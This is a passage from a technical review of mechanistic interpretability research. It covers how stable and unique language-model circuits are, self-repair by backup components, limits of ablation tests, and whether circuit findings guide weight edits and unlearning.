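Méloux and colleagues conclude that stability falls in larger models, but some of this apparent effect may come from searches that failed. On IOI and agreement, the Llama circuits give a different answer from the model on 66% to 80% of prompts, so they explain little of its behaviour. On freshly generated IOI datasets, the circuit error for Llama 3.2 1B was only 0.15, and the Jaccard index was 0.86, close to the 0.88 for GPT-2 small.

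The choice of settings can matter even more than the sample. For the greater-than task in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges. Another version, with different patched values and a different way of averaging scores, found a circuit of 10 edges. The two circuits shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086, but had similar circuit errors of 0.19 and 0.20.

Unstable results don't prove that a circuit is non-identifiable. Some of the variation may come from small samples or rough estimates and would shrink with more data or a better method, while non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Because this rule compares edges, a circuit could fail it even if every version of the circuit did the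 same job.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different edges also differ in function. In their main task, a prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target. The rule is the same whichever words are used, so they could vary how common the words were in the training data without changing the task.

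The study used four frequency bands with matched word lengths, plus a control that mixed the bands. Three independent samples per condition in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) gave 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, starts with the whole network and tests each edge by replacing its value with the one from a corrupted prompt. It removes the edge if the output stays close enough to the full model's, as measured by KL divergence.

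The circuits seemed to specialise by frequency. Those from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model. But even within one band, repeated searches found quite different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three searches.

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether the differences mattered by starting with the edges found in all five conditions, which they call the universal core. They then added the edges found in only one condition and measured how much accuracy improved on that condition and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the average improvement on the other conditions divided by the improvement on the condition where the edges were found. It would be near 100% if the edges helped equally on every condition and much lower if they were specialised.

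| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Transfer efficiency | Share of circuit accuracy kept by the universal core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81.4% | 71.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92.6% | 66.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.4% | 53.3% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94.4% | 44.7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97.0% | 13.7% |

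In the largest model, the edges that seemed specialised for one band raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and 73.3 points elsewhere. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 point. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, because the circuits look adapted to different inputs but the added edges help almost equally on all of them.

The last column shows that keeping only the edges on which every condition agrees is too strict. When the researchers kept edges found in at least three of the five conditions, they recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. They excluded the smallest model from this estimate because it does the task poorly, with accuracy between 30% and 67%. The searches seem to find different but interchangeable routes, so few edges appear every time even though most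 searches capture what the task needs.

Whole circuits also transferred well on average, but not equally in both directions. In Pythia 1.4B, circuits found with rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on common words, while circuits found with common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the common-word circuits' edges. That is plausible, but a researcher who searched only with common words would still have a circuit that works noticeably worse on rare ones.

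### Whether the test could have found a real difference

High transfer would mean little if the method always produced it, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task with two rules and trained ten small transformers on it. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating MLPs did the reverse. These ablations confirmed, before any circuit search, that the rules used different components.

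The same search and transfer tests separated the two rules in all six models. The mean Jaccard index was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about $-6\%$, so edges specific to one rule slightly hurt the other. This makes the copying result more convincing, though the control is much simpler than two mechanisms competing inside a pretrained model.

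A replication on subject–verb agreement produced another 75 circuits. Transfer efficiency between the matched frequency bands was 94% to 99%, and edges shared by at least three conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The advantage of rare-word circuits did not recur, which is consistent with circuit size having caused it in the copying task.

Showing that there is one mechanism also requires evidence about the algorithm. Earlier work describes copying in two steps. Previous-token heads record which token came before each position, and induction heads use this to find the earlier occurrence of a repeated sequence and copy what followed. In Pythia 1.4B, all 25 heads with the attention pattern expected of induction heads belonged to the universal core. This supports a shared algorithm, although attention patterns alone don't show what information a head carries.

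Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band did no better. But the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia 410M. The model may already have computed the answer by then, so the result mostly shows that it represents the answer the same way for common and rare words. The result is weaker evidence that the model computes the answer the same way for both.

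The equivalence also depends on how researchers ablate the rest of the network. The main tests used values from corrupted prompts, as the search did. Under zero ablation, circuits in models with at least 410 million parameters fell to near-chance accuracy, so there was little performance left to compare. The search also included or excluded each edge for all token positions at once, so it could miss differences in the positions where the model uses an edge.

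### Keeping edges or keeping whole components

A circuit's score also depends on whether the evaluation is edge-level or source-level. An edge-level evaluation keeps normal values only on the selected edges. If any of a head's outgoing edges is selected, a source-level evaluation keeps normal values on all of them.

Suppose a head sends information to 50 later components and the circuit includes two of those connections. An edge-level test ablates the other 48, but a source-level test leaves them on and so evaluates a much larger circuit than the one the researcher reported.

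Bayat Makou and colleagues compared source-level and edge-level evaluation on the universal core, the edges common to every condition. Source-level evaluation raised the core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest, where the edge-level score was about 12%. These figures apply only to the core, and complete circuits would have less room to improve, but someone using the source-level score would have concluded that the core was almost enough to do the task.

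The gap can also go the other way. Miller and colleagues found that ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the IOI circuit's score, possibly because it also removed connections that worked against the correct answer. Either way, an explanation that names particular connections should be tested with only those connections. A developer who plans to cut two connections learns little from an experiment that kept the other 48 intact.

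### Voting on which components belong

If repeated searches disagree, one option is to keep only the components they mostly agree on. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure with a mathematical guarantee. The procedure works with any search method that returns a list of components or edges.

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability $p$, and run the search on what remains.
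2. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments) and count how often the search selects each component.
3. Include a component if the votes show, with high statistical confidence, that its chance of selection is above a threshold $\tau$. Exclude it if its chance of being left out is above $\tau$.
4. Abstain on everything else, and leave those components out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers up to $r$ changes to the dataset, where a change adds, removes or replaces one example, and

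$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

Suppose two datasets differ by $r$ changes. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove every example that differs, so the search runs on the same data in both cases. A component's chance of selection can therefore differ by at most $1-p^r$ between the two datasets. If that chance is above $\tau$ for the original dataset, it stays above one half for the changed one as long as $\tau-(1-p^r)\ge 1/2$. Solving for $r$ gives the formula.

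With $\tau=0.95$ and $p=0.6$, the settings for the vision experiments, the formula gives $r=1$. Changing one image could lower a component's chance of selection from 0.95 to 0.55. That is still a majority, but it is below the 0.95 threshold, so a new run could abstain on the component. Anani and colleagues state their theorem as though the thresholded decision cannot change, but their proof covers only the majority decision. Components on which the first run abstained have no guarantee and could enter the circuit after a change.

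Larger guarantees require more deletion. For the greater-than task, Anani and colleagues report $r=50$ with $p=0.99$ and $\tau=0.90$. The dataset has 100 prompts, so each run keeps one on average. An edge therefore passes the vote only if the search selects it from almost any prompt. This is a demanding test of consistency, but it may exclude edges that matter only for some prompts.

They tested the method with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small. The certified circuits matched the ordinary ones at 100% accuracy on prompts like those used in the search, while keeping fewer edges: 12.9% rather than 30% for IOI, and 1% rather than 4% for greater-than. On a version of IOI with harder distractors, the certified circuit reached 91% accuracy and the ordinary one 85%, although the full model scored only 79%. The researchers report the settings that gave the best accuracy for each language task, so these comparisons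 are somewhat favourable.

In vision, the largest gain was on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers. The certified circuits for ResNet-101 reached 94% accuracy, compared with 60% for ordinary circuits (a relative gain of 56%). But the full network scores only 7% on these images. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so one that always answered "crocodile" would get a perfect score for crocodiles. The results show that certified circuits are good at producing the intended class, but not that they are faithful to the network's behaviour, since the network usually gets these images wrong.

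The guarantee concerns which components the search selects when the dataset changes. It doesn't cover changes to the network or show that the selected circuit is the only good one. If a search method consistently favours one of several equivalent circuits, voting will make that choice look very stable. Unlike the certificates of Hadad and colleagues, the guarantee also doesn't cover the circuit's agreement with the network.

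### Whether one explanation is necessary

One response is that a circuit explanation doesn't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic position that an explanation only has to be useful, for example by predicting what a network will do or helping people control it. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions. Somani's account of debuggability also allows several circuits for one behaviour.

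The physics comparison works because the two formulations predict the same experimental results. But circuits that perform equally well with everything else ablated can imply different predictions about the intact network. In the earlier two-unit network, $\{h_1\}$ and $\{h_2\}$ are both faithful, but as a complete explanation, $\{h_1\}$ implies that setting $h_1$ to 0 can change the output, while $\{h_2\}$ implies that it can't.

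Perfect interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't show that two mappings are equally useful. In the XOR experiments, Méloux and colleagues tested each mapping by intervening on the neurons that it linked to the algorithm's variables. Two mappings that use different neurons can each pass their own test without predicting the results of the other's. To show that they are equally useful, a researcher would have to apply the same interventions to the network and compare both mappings' predictions.

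Counterfactual closure provides a way to do this. Suppose two explanations are closed over the same inputs and the same interventions, with tolerance $\varepsilon$, and we compare the same output. Let $N$ be the network's output for some input and intervention, and let $H_1$ and $H_2$ be the two predictions. If $d$ is an ordinary distance, then

$$d(H_1,H_2)\le d(H_1,N)+d(N,H_2)\le 2\varepsilon.$$

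Two explanations can use different edges, or even different algorithms, and a developer can safely use either within a shared set of interventions. Each explanation must correctly predict the network's behavior under every intervention in that set, including those on components it leaves out. Agreement between the explanations is not enough, because both could be wrong. Their predictions may differ outside the set, so the choice between them could matter after an unusual weight edit.

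The copying experiments are only a partial test. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed a whole circuit and kept the rest of the network, accuracy fell to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the others. Removing any of the circuits therefore has nearly the same effect, and none leaves a complete bypass under this drastic kind of ablation. A finer test would cut only the edges that appear in one circuit but not in another, leaving the rest of the model intact. It would show whether those edges matter when alternatives such as backup components are available, and which circuit's prediction is right.

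Until someone runs that test, voting is a better guide to which edges are enough to produce a behaviour than to which edges a developer must remove to stop it. An edge found in only one of three searches may be noise, or it may provide a route that the network can use when the edges found more often are removed.

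## Redundant pathways and self-repair

Networks can have redundant pathways. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

A behaviour can survive the removal of a component for several reasons:

- A parallel route was doing the same job all along, like the second of two units that copy the same input. Its output doesn't change after the removal.
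- A backup starts contributing, or contributes more, only after the removal.
- Normalization rescales what is left. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a component usually shrinks the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows.

A researcher can tell these apart by removing the component while holding everything else at its values from the intact run. This stops a backup from compensating and stops normalization from rescaling. A parallel route still works because its output is unchanged.

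### How researchers found self-repair

After knocking out the Name Movers, Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that now had the largest direct influence on the output. They called the top eight Backup Name Mover Heads. Before the knockout, four of these behaved much like Name Movers, two copied both names equally, and two mostly copied the repeated name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so it learns not to depend on any one of them.

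McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. So dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2. They used 1,209 factual-recall prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by replacing its output with values from other prompts. They then compared each layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers process the changed input.

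"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that, for most layers and prompts, ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would. The damage should have been at least as large, since later layers may also need the ablated layer's output. In the paper's examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one contribute more, which is called the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. It was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in compensation.

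Much of this compensation came from weaker suppression by late MLP blocks, not from a backup. These blocks tend to lower the logit of the token the model ranks highest, and they lower it less when an attention layer stops raising it. Suppose a layer adds 1 to a logit and a later MLP subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the layer also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, although no other component has taken over the layer's function. Almost all the compensation at layer 23 was of this kind.

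Earlier work on self-repair had focused on whole layers and narrow tasks. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied the effect of removing single attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head eliminates a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

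They also worked out how much normalization can contribute. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the scaling factors before and after the ablation, $\ell$ the original logit and $\Delta D$ the change in the head's direct effect. If nothing else reacts,

$$\Delta \ell=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

If the logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.30-0.51=-0.21$, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the loss. In practice, Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they offer this figure only as a rough guide.

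Much of the remaining self-repair came from a few neurons whose opposing effect weakened when the head was ablated. In Llama 7B, one neuron alone often made up for 10% of a head's direct effect. But the neurons changed with the prompt. For one well-studied head in Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation.

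Self-repair in the IOI circuit also involves more than one mechanism. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of it to two Negative Name Mover Heads, which normally suppress the name that the Name Movers promote and work differently from the backup heads.

### Whether backups really switch on

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of what looks like a backup switching on is a connection that was already active. The eight IOI backups' combined direct contribution to the logit difference was 0.57 in the intact model and 1.68 after the researchers removed the Name Movers. The contribution rose gradually as more Name Movers were removed. Normalization wasn't the main cause, because the backups kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the researchers froze the scaling factors.

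Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make the stronger claim that compensation is a fixed response to the removed signal. They studied four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge short statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons (the core) carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting the core, the researchers varied its signal. If a core neuron has activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on the matching statement with the opposite answer, they set it to

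$$a_\lambda=\frac{a+a'}{2}+\lambda\,\frac{a-a'}{2}.$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neuron no longer separates the two statements, and $-1$ when it signals the opposite answer.

An ordinary ablation also applies a dose, but the researcher doesn't control its size. Suppose the neuron's activations on the two statements are 4 and 0. Setting the neuron to zero on the first statement is a dose of $-1$, which reverses the signal. If the activations are 10 and 6, the same ablation is a dose of $-4$, four times what a reversal takes. Some of the noise in earlier studies may therefore come from ablations that were much stronger on some prompts than on others.

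Between doses of $-1$ and 1, the contribution of a downstream component $r$ to the verdict was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

Of the 81 downstream components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. In 52 of these the slope was negative, meaning they contributed more as the core's signal weakened, and Ahmad and colleagues call them counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. If a component switched on only in an emergency, its contribution would instead stay flat and then jump. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads that the intervention could reach followed the same linear pattern, all as counterweights.

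The two studies are more compatible than their terminology suggests. A head that contributes to the correct answer in the intact model, and contributes more after the Name Movers are removed, has a negative slope even though it never opposes the answer. If such slopes are stable, a high-level model could include them and predict the compensation.

The true/false experiments, however, cover only one task at one token position, and the 81 components were selected because their weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The lines also stop fitting beyond a full reversal, where the response levels off. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues audited, well below the earlier estimate of 30%, but the tasks and measures differ too much for one figure to replace the other.

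Components also seem to oppose each other commonly when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly cancelled the one before it through roughly the first two-thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs was about $-0.2$, where $-1$ means exactly opposite directions and unrelated vectors would be close to zero. Scaling one layer's output changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion. Removing a layer in such a model would therefore also remove the next layer's correction of it.

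They found no such pattern in GPT-2. Most of the evidence on backup heads comes from that model, so it may not generalize well to how newer models compensate. The newer models in these studies are still small by 2026 standards.

Some circuits have no backup that researchers can find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) deleted the edges of a circuit for animacy (whether something is alive) in four models, then ran the same search on what remained. The second search found only circuits with almost no faithfulness. This fits the copying experiments on Pythia, where removing a whole circuit nearly always destroyed the behaviour. The search could still have missed a backup that is spread over many edges or appears only on other data, as the animacy paper acknowledges.

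### Causes that single tests miss

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) traces part of the difficulty to the idea of causation behind ablation tests, which assume that a component matters if the output would have been different without it. Philosophers have long known that this assumption fails when an effect has several causes that are each sufficient on their own.

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. This is a case of overdetermination. Either throw alone would have shattered the bottle, so by the counterfactual test neither caused it to shatter. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have hit a moment later, her throw preempts his. Mueller classes backup heads as preemption, which is easier to detect because a researcher who has found one cause can remove it and see what takes its place. With overdetermination,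 removing either cause alone has no effect, so the researcher doesn't know what to remove first.

Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model. Components' contributions usually add up, so removing one of several still has a measurable effect. The exception occurs when a later stage saturates. If two neurons each push a third close to its maximum, removing only one of them barely changes the third. Mueller argues against accepting a few missed causes, because networks may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, which would make the errors systematic.

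The other problem is that counterfactual dependence isn't transitive. Suppose a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they ducked. The hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder.

A network with one hidden unit can behave in the same way. The input $a$ is 1 if there is a boulder, the unit $d$ copies it (the hiker ducks), and the output is

$$y=1-\max(0,\,a-d).$$

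When $a=1$, the unit is on and $y=1$. Setting $d$ to 0 changes $y$ to 0. Setting $a$ to 0 changes $d$ to 0 but leaves $y$ at 1. So $y$ depends on $d$ and $d$ depends on $a$, but $y$ doesn't depend on $a$. A search that keeps only what changes the output would keep $d$ and drop $a$, the input that drives it. A developer who concluded that the link from $a$ to $d$ was useless and cut it would break the network whenever $a=1$.

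Mueller shows that such a search can miss upstream features in Pythia 70M. (A feature is a direction in the activations that an auxiliary network has identified as meaningful.) An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a layer 3 feature for "the next number" with no inputs. When Mueller searched for what changed that feature, rather than what changed the final output, he found detectors for single numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences. He also found features for citation brackets, which probably reflect the sample of text. Keeping every local dependence would soon make the circuit unreadable.

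### Why single ablations cannot establish closure

Testing components one at a time can't establish counterfactual closure, which also covers combinations of changes. Gong and colleagues prove that a network can contain a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component that score the same on every measure taken from the intact model, including the effect of ablating each one alone. The two differ only after the primary component is removed.

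Backups in real networks are less well hidden, but removing components one at a time still greatly understates their joint effect. In the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

With $n$ components there are $2^n$ combinations to test. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, that is about $2\times10^{43}$, and varying the prompts or the patched values adds more. Testing only small groups is feasible, since there are just 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. But if four components are each sufficient, removing any two or three of them has no effect, and only a test that removes all four detects their contribution.

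One shortcut is to fix a set $S$ that has already been found, remove it, and then test every other component. Write $\delta_M$ for the change in the logits when a set $M$ is ablated. The interaction between two components $u$ and $s$ is whatever their joint effect adds to their separate effects:

$$I_{\{u,s\}}=\delta_{\{u,s\}}-\delta_{\{u\}}-\delta_{\{s\}}.$$

For the two units that copy one input, this is $1-0-0=1$ when the input is 1. Larger groups have interactions defined in the same way. Gong and colleagues show that the effect of ablating $u$ after removing $S$ is its effect alone plus its interactions with every non-empty subset of $S$:

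$$\delta_{S\cup\{u\}}-\delta_S=\delta_{\{u\}}+\sum_{\varnothing\ne R\subseteq S}I_{R\cup\{u\}}.$$

The amount of computation therefore grows only in proportion to the number of candidates. The method, conditional co-ablation, ranks components by how much their effect grows once $S$ is removed. On the IOI circuit, with the three Name Movers as $S$, it separated the eight known backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best standard method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When the researchers instead removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method depends on removing the right heads first.

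Interactions with opposite signs may also cancel in the sum, so a component can seem not to matter when all of $S$ is removed but still matter when only part of $S$ is removed.

### Living with backups

One response is to add the backup heads to the circuit. Gong and colleagues started with an IOI circuit that lacked them and compared the effect of removing the Name Movers from the circuit and from the full model, finding a gap of 0.47. Adding the eight heads ranked highest by their method cut the gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at about 0.50. Enlarging a circuit this way also worked better than adding random heads in eight other models, but in only five did it beat the stronger control of adding the model's own next-best induction heads.

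Including backups makes the circuit less compact, and there is no obvious point to stop adding them. The larger circuit may also be only slightly safer in the worst case. Under Wang and colleagues' greedy search, the full IOI circuit did about as badly as the naive one, which has no backups.

A researcher can instead restrict which interventions an explanation has to cover. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalization factors, patching single paths instead of whole components, or avoiding zero ablation, because ablations can push a network into states that no input produces. They also point out that circuit discovery only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, which is often still possible when self-repair is partial. Restricting the interventions is reasonable for describing a model, but the explanation then no longer predicts the effects of many changes developers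 make. For example, setting a head's output weights to zero is a zero ablation on every input, and the edited model recomputes its normalization factors every time it runs.

The remaining option is to keep the broad claim and search for combinations of components that refute it. Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise between testing single components and testing every combination. He also recommends injecting high activations into inactive components, which can reveal a sufficient cause without removing the alternatives. But if three components are each sufficient, removing the first and then the second changes nothing, which gives a greedy search no signal to continue to the third. The sets that a successful search finds may also explain little. Those that Wang and colleagues found mixed heads from different classes and usually had no clear interpretation.

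This approach doesn't give certainty, because an unsuccessful search proves closure only if it covers every case. A developer planning a single deletion needs much less. She can make that deletion, measure the behaviour, and repeat the circuit search on the remaining network. This would have exposed the IOI backups, but it doesn't show what the next deletion would do.

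## Permanent weight edits and further training

A developer who repairs a model by changing its weights needs the repair to work on inputs she hasn't tried and to last through later training. A circuit can describe the unedited model well and still be a poor guide to such a repair. In a 2023 test, knowing which layers seemed to hold a fact barely helped researchers choose which layer to edit.

### What a circuit has to predict

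To guide a weight edit, an explanation has to predict three things before anyone makes the edit.

1. The target behaviour changes on every input in the declared domain.
2. Other behaviour stays the same.
3. The change persists when someone trains the model further.

Counterfactual closure covers the first two if the admissible interventions include the edit and the domain includes inputs on which nothing should change. Persistence requires a larger set of admissible interventions. Further training is also a weight edit, but gradient descent determines it, so the set would have to include every change that training is likely to make.

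Most of the measures come from research on editing facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, score edits that make a model give a false answer, such as a country other than France for "Paris is located in". If the false answer has probability $p$ before the edit and $p'$ after it, the rewrite score is

$$\frac{p'-p}{1-p}.$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores about 0.90. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score uses prompts about similar subjects, such as Marseille, whose answers should stay as they were. If the false answer has probability $q$ on such a prompt before the edit and $q'$ after it, the score is

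$$1-\frac{|q'-q|}{0.5+|q-0.5|},$$

so 1 means no change and 0 means the largest change possible.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, add broader checks. They test the edited facts with multiple-choice questions, because an edit may hold only for the wording it was trained on, and they check for wider damage with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Following Deeb and Roger, they measure an edit's persistence by splitting the edited facts in half, retraining the model on the true answers for one half, and testing it on the other. If the facts are independent, the retraining data contains nothing about the second half, so any true answers that return must come from information still in the weights.

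All these measures score the edit, not the explanation behind it. An edit can succeed even though the explanation that suggested it was wrong.

### Where a model stores a fact and where an edit works

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing, a form of activation patching, shows where to edit a model. The researcher adds random noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restores activations from the clean run and measures how much of the answer's lost probability comes back. Two leading editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, edited early-to-middle MLP layers because those layers had the largest tracing effects on average. If tracing shows where to edit, edits to a given layer should succeed more often for the facts that tracing locates there.

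Hase and colleagues used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already completed correctly. For each fact, they applied ROME, which makes a small structured change to one MLP weight matrix, at nine layers. They compared the rewrite score at each layer with the tracing effect there. The correlation was $-0.13$ at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. A regression on the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

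ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and the 94.7% probably reflects mostly the poor results at the last layer. But the conclusion doesn't depend on ROME. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and on other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and although much of the variance remained unexplained, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer to a noisy prompt. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

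Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Suppose tracing correctly finds that layer 5 adds 3 to the logit of "France". An edit at layer 15 that adds 5 to the logit of "Sweden" changes the answer, even though layer 5 still contributes the original fact.

They therefore think that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing is used to find where the model's representations carry a fact, and editing to find where best to intervene to change what the model expresses. On this view, the result undermines the common practice of confirming a localization by editing the place it points to, but it doesn't refute tracing. The result is also little evidence about full circuits, because a tracing map only picks out layers. With an explanation that included the route from storage to output, researchers could have predicted that a later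 edit would override the fact.

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) adapted alignment training to find the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a chosen location. In their example, optimal edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the whole model, so a successful edit was little or no evidence that the location encoded the behaviour. As with flexible alignment maps, the test needs a control, in this case edits at random locations.

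### Removing knowledge at its source

Guo and colleagues replied that localization can help if it finds the right stage of the computation. They grouped causal tracing with other methods that measure only a component's effect on the output, and suspected that these methods favour the components that extract a fact and format it as an answer. Many facts pass through those components, but the knowledge enters earlier. Editing the extraction stage would then override the answer without changing the underlying knowledge, and a prompt in another format might still reach the fact by a different route.

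They instead targeted the lookup stage, in which MLP layers add information about a subject to its representation. For a set of 1,567 athletes, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict each athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, and picked the layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. For more varied facts, they first found the components that write the answer directly to the logits, then the MLPs that had the largest effect through those components.

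The researchers fine-tuned only the selected components in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The training rewarded the new answers while preserving other facts and ordinary text prediction. The lookup edits had no size advantage over most of the comparison methods, which could change the same number of parameters.

The main experiment edited models to assign 16 or 64 athletes to the wrong sport. Only the lookup edits carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they beat every other localization by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer. Hase and colleagues also tested paraphrases, but those kept the original sentence-completion format, so an override could pass. This may partly explain why the two studies reached different conclusions about localization.

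Retraining on half the athletes recovered up to 63% of the forgotten information about the others when the edits followed causal tracing, but only about 20% when the edits targeted the lookup layers. If these figures are raw accuracies, 20% is worse than guessing among three sports, so the retrained model must often have kept its new, false answers. Probes could also still read the original sport in early layters with almost 100% accuracy after some of the edits guided by effects on the output. But Guo and colleagues had also used probes to choose the lookup layers, so the relearning result is more independent evidence.

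That evidence comes from a single task. Another experiment changed the sport of every basketball player, every baseball player or every footballer to golf. Retraining on half the basketball players could teach the model a rule that covers the other half, so recovery wouldn't show that any knowledge had survived. On the more varied facts, the original answers did not return with any localization method, so relearning could not distinguish the methods. The retraining was ordinary supervised training, and none of the studies discussed here tests whether a circuit-guided edit survives reinforcement learning.

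Side effects are a more general worry, because components often serve several tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components are stable across inputs but overlap heavily between tasks, so editing a component may change unrelated behaviour. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples, so editing the neurons found on a few examples may miss the rest of the task. This concern applies less to edits that target a direction in the activations.

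### Removing features from a classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits from such directions. To find the directions, they trained sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that express an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, plus an error term. Human raters found the features significantly easier to interpret than neurons. The circuits were also smaller, with fewer than 100 nodes explaining most of Pythia 70M's performance on subject–verb agreement, whereas about 1,500 neurons explained only half.

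Marks and colleagues used these circuits in a four-step method, SHIFT, to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong rule. The classifier was supposed to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but in the training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the labels fitted gender just as well as profession.

1. Find the feature circuit behind the classifier's accuracy on the training data.
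2. Have a person inspect each feature, by looking at the text that activates it and the words it promotes, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the same data.

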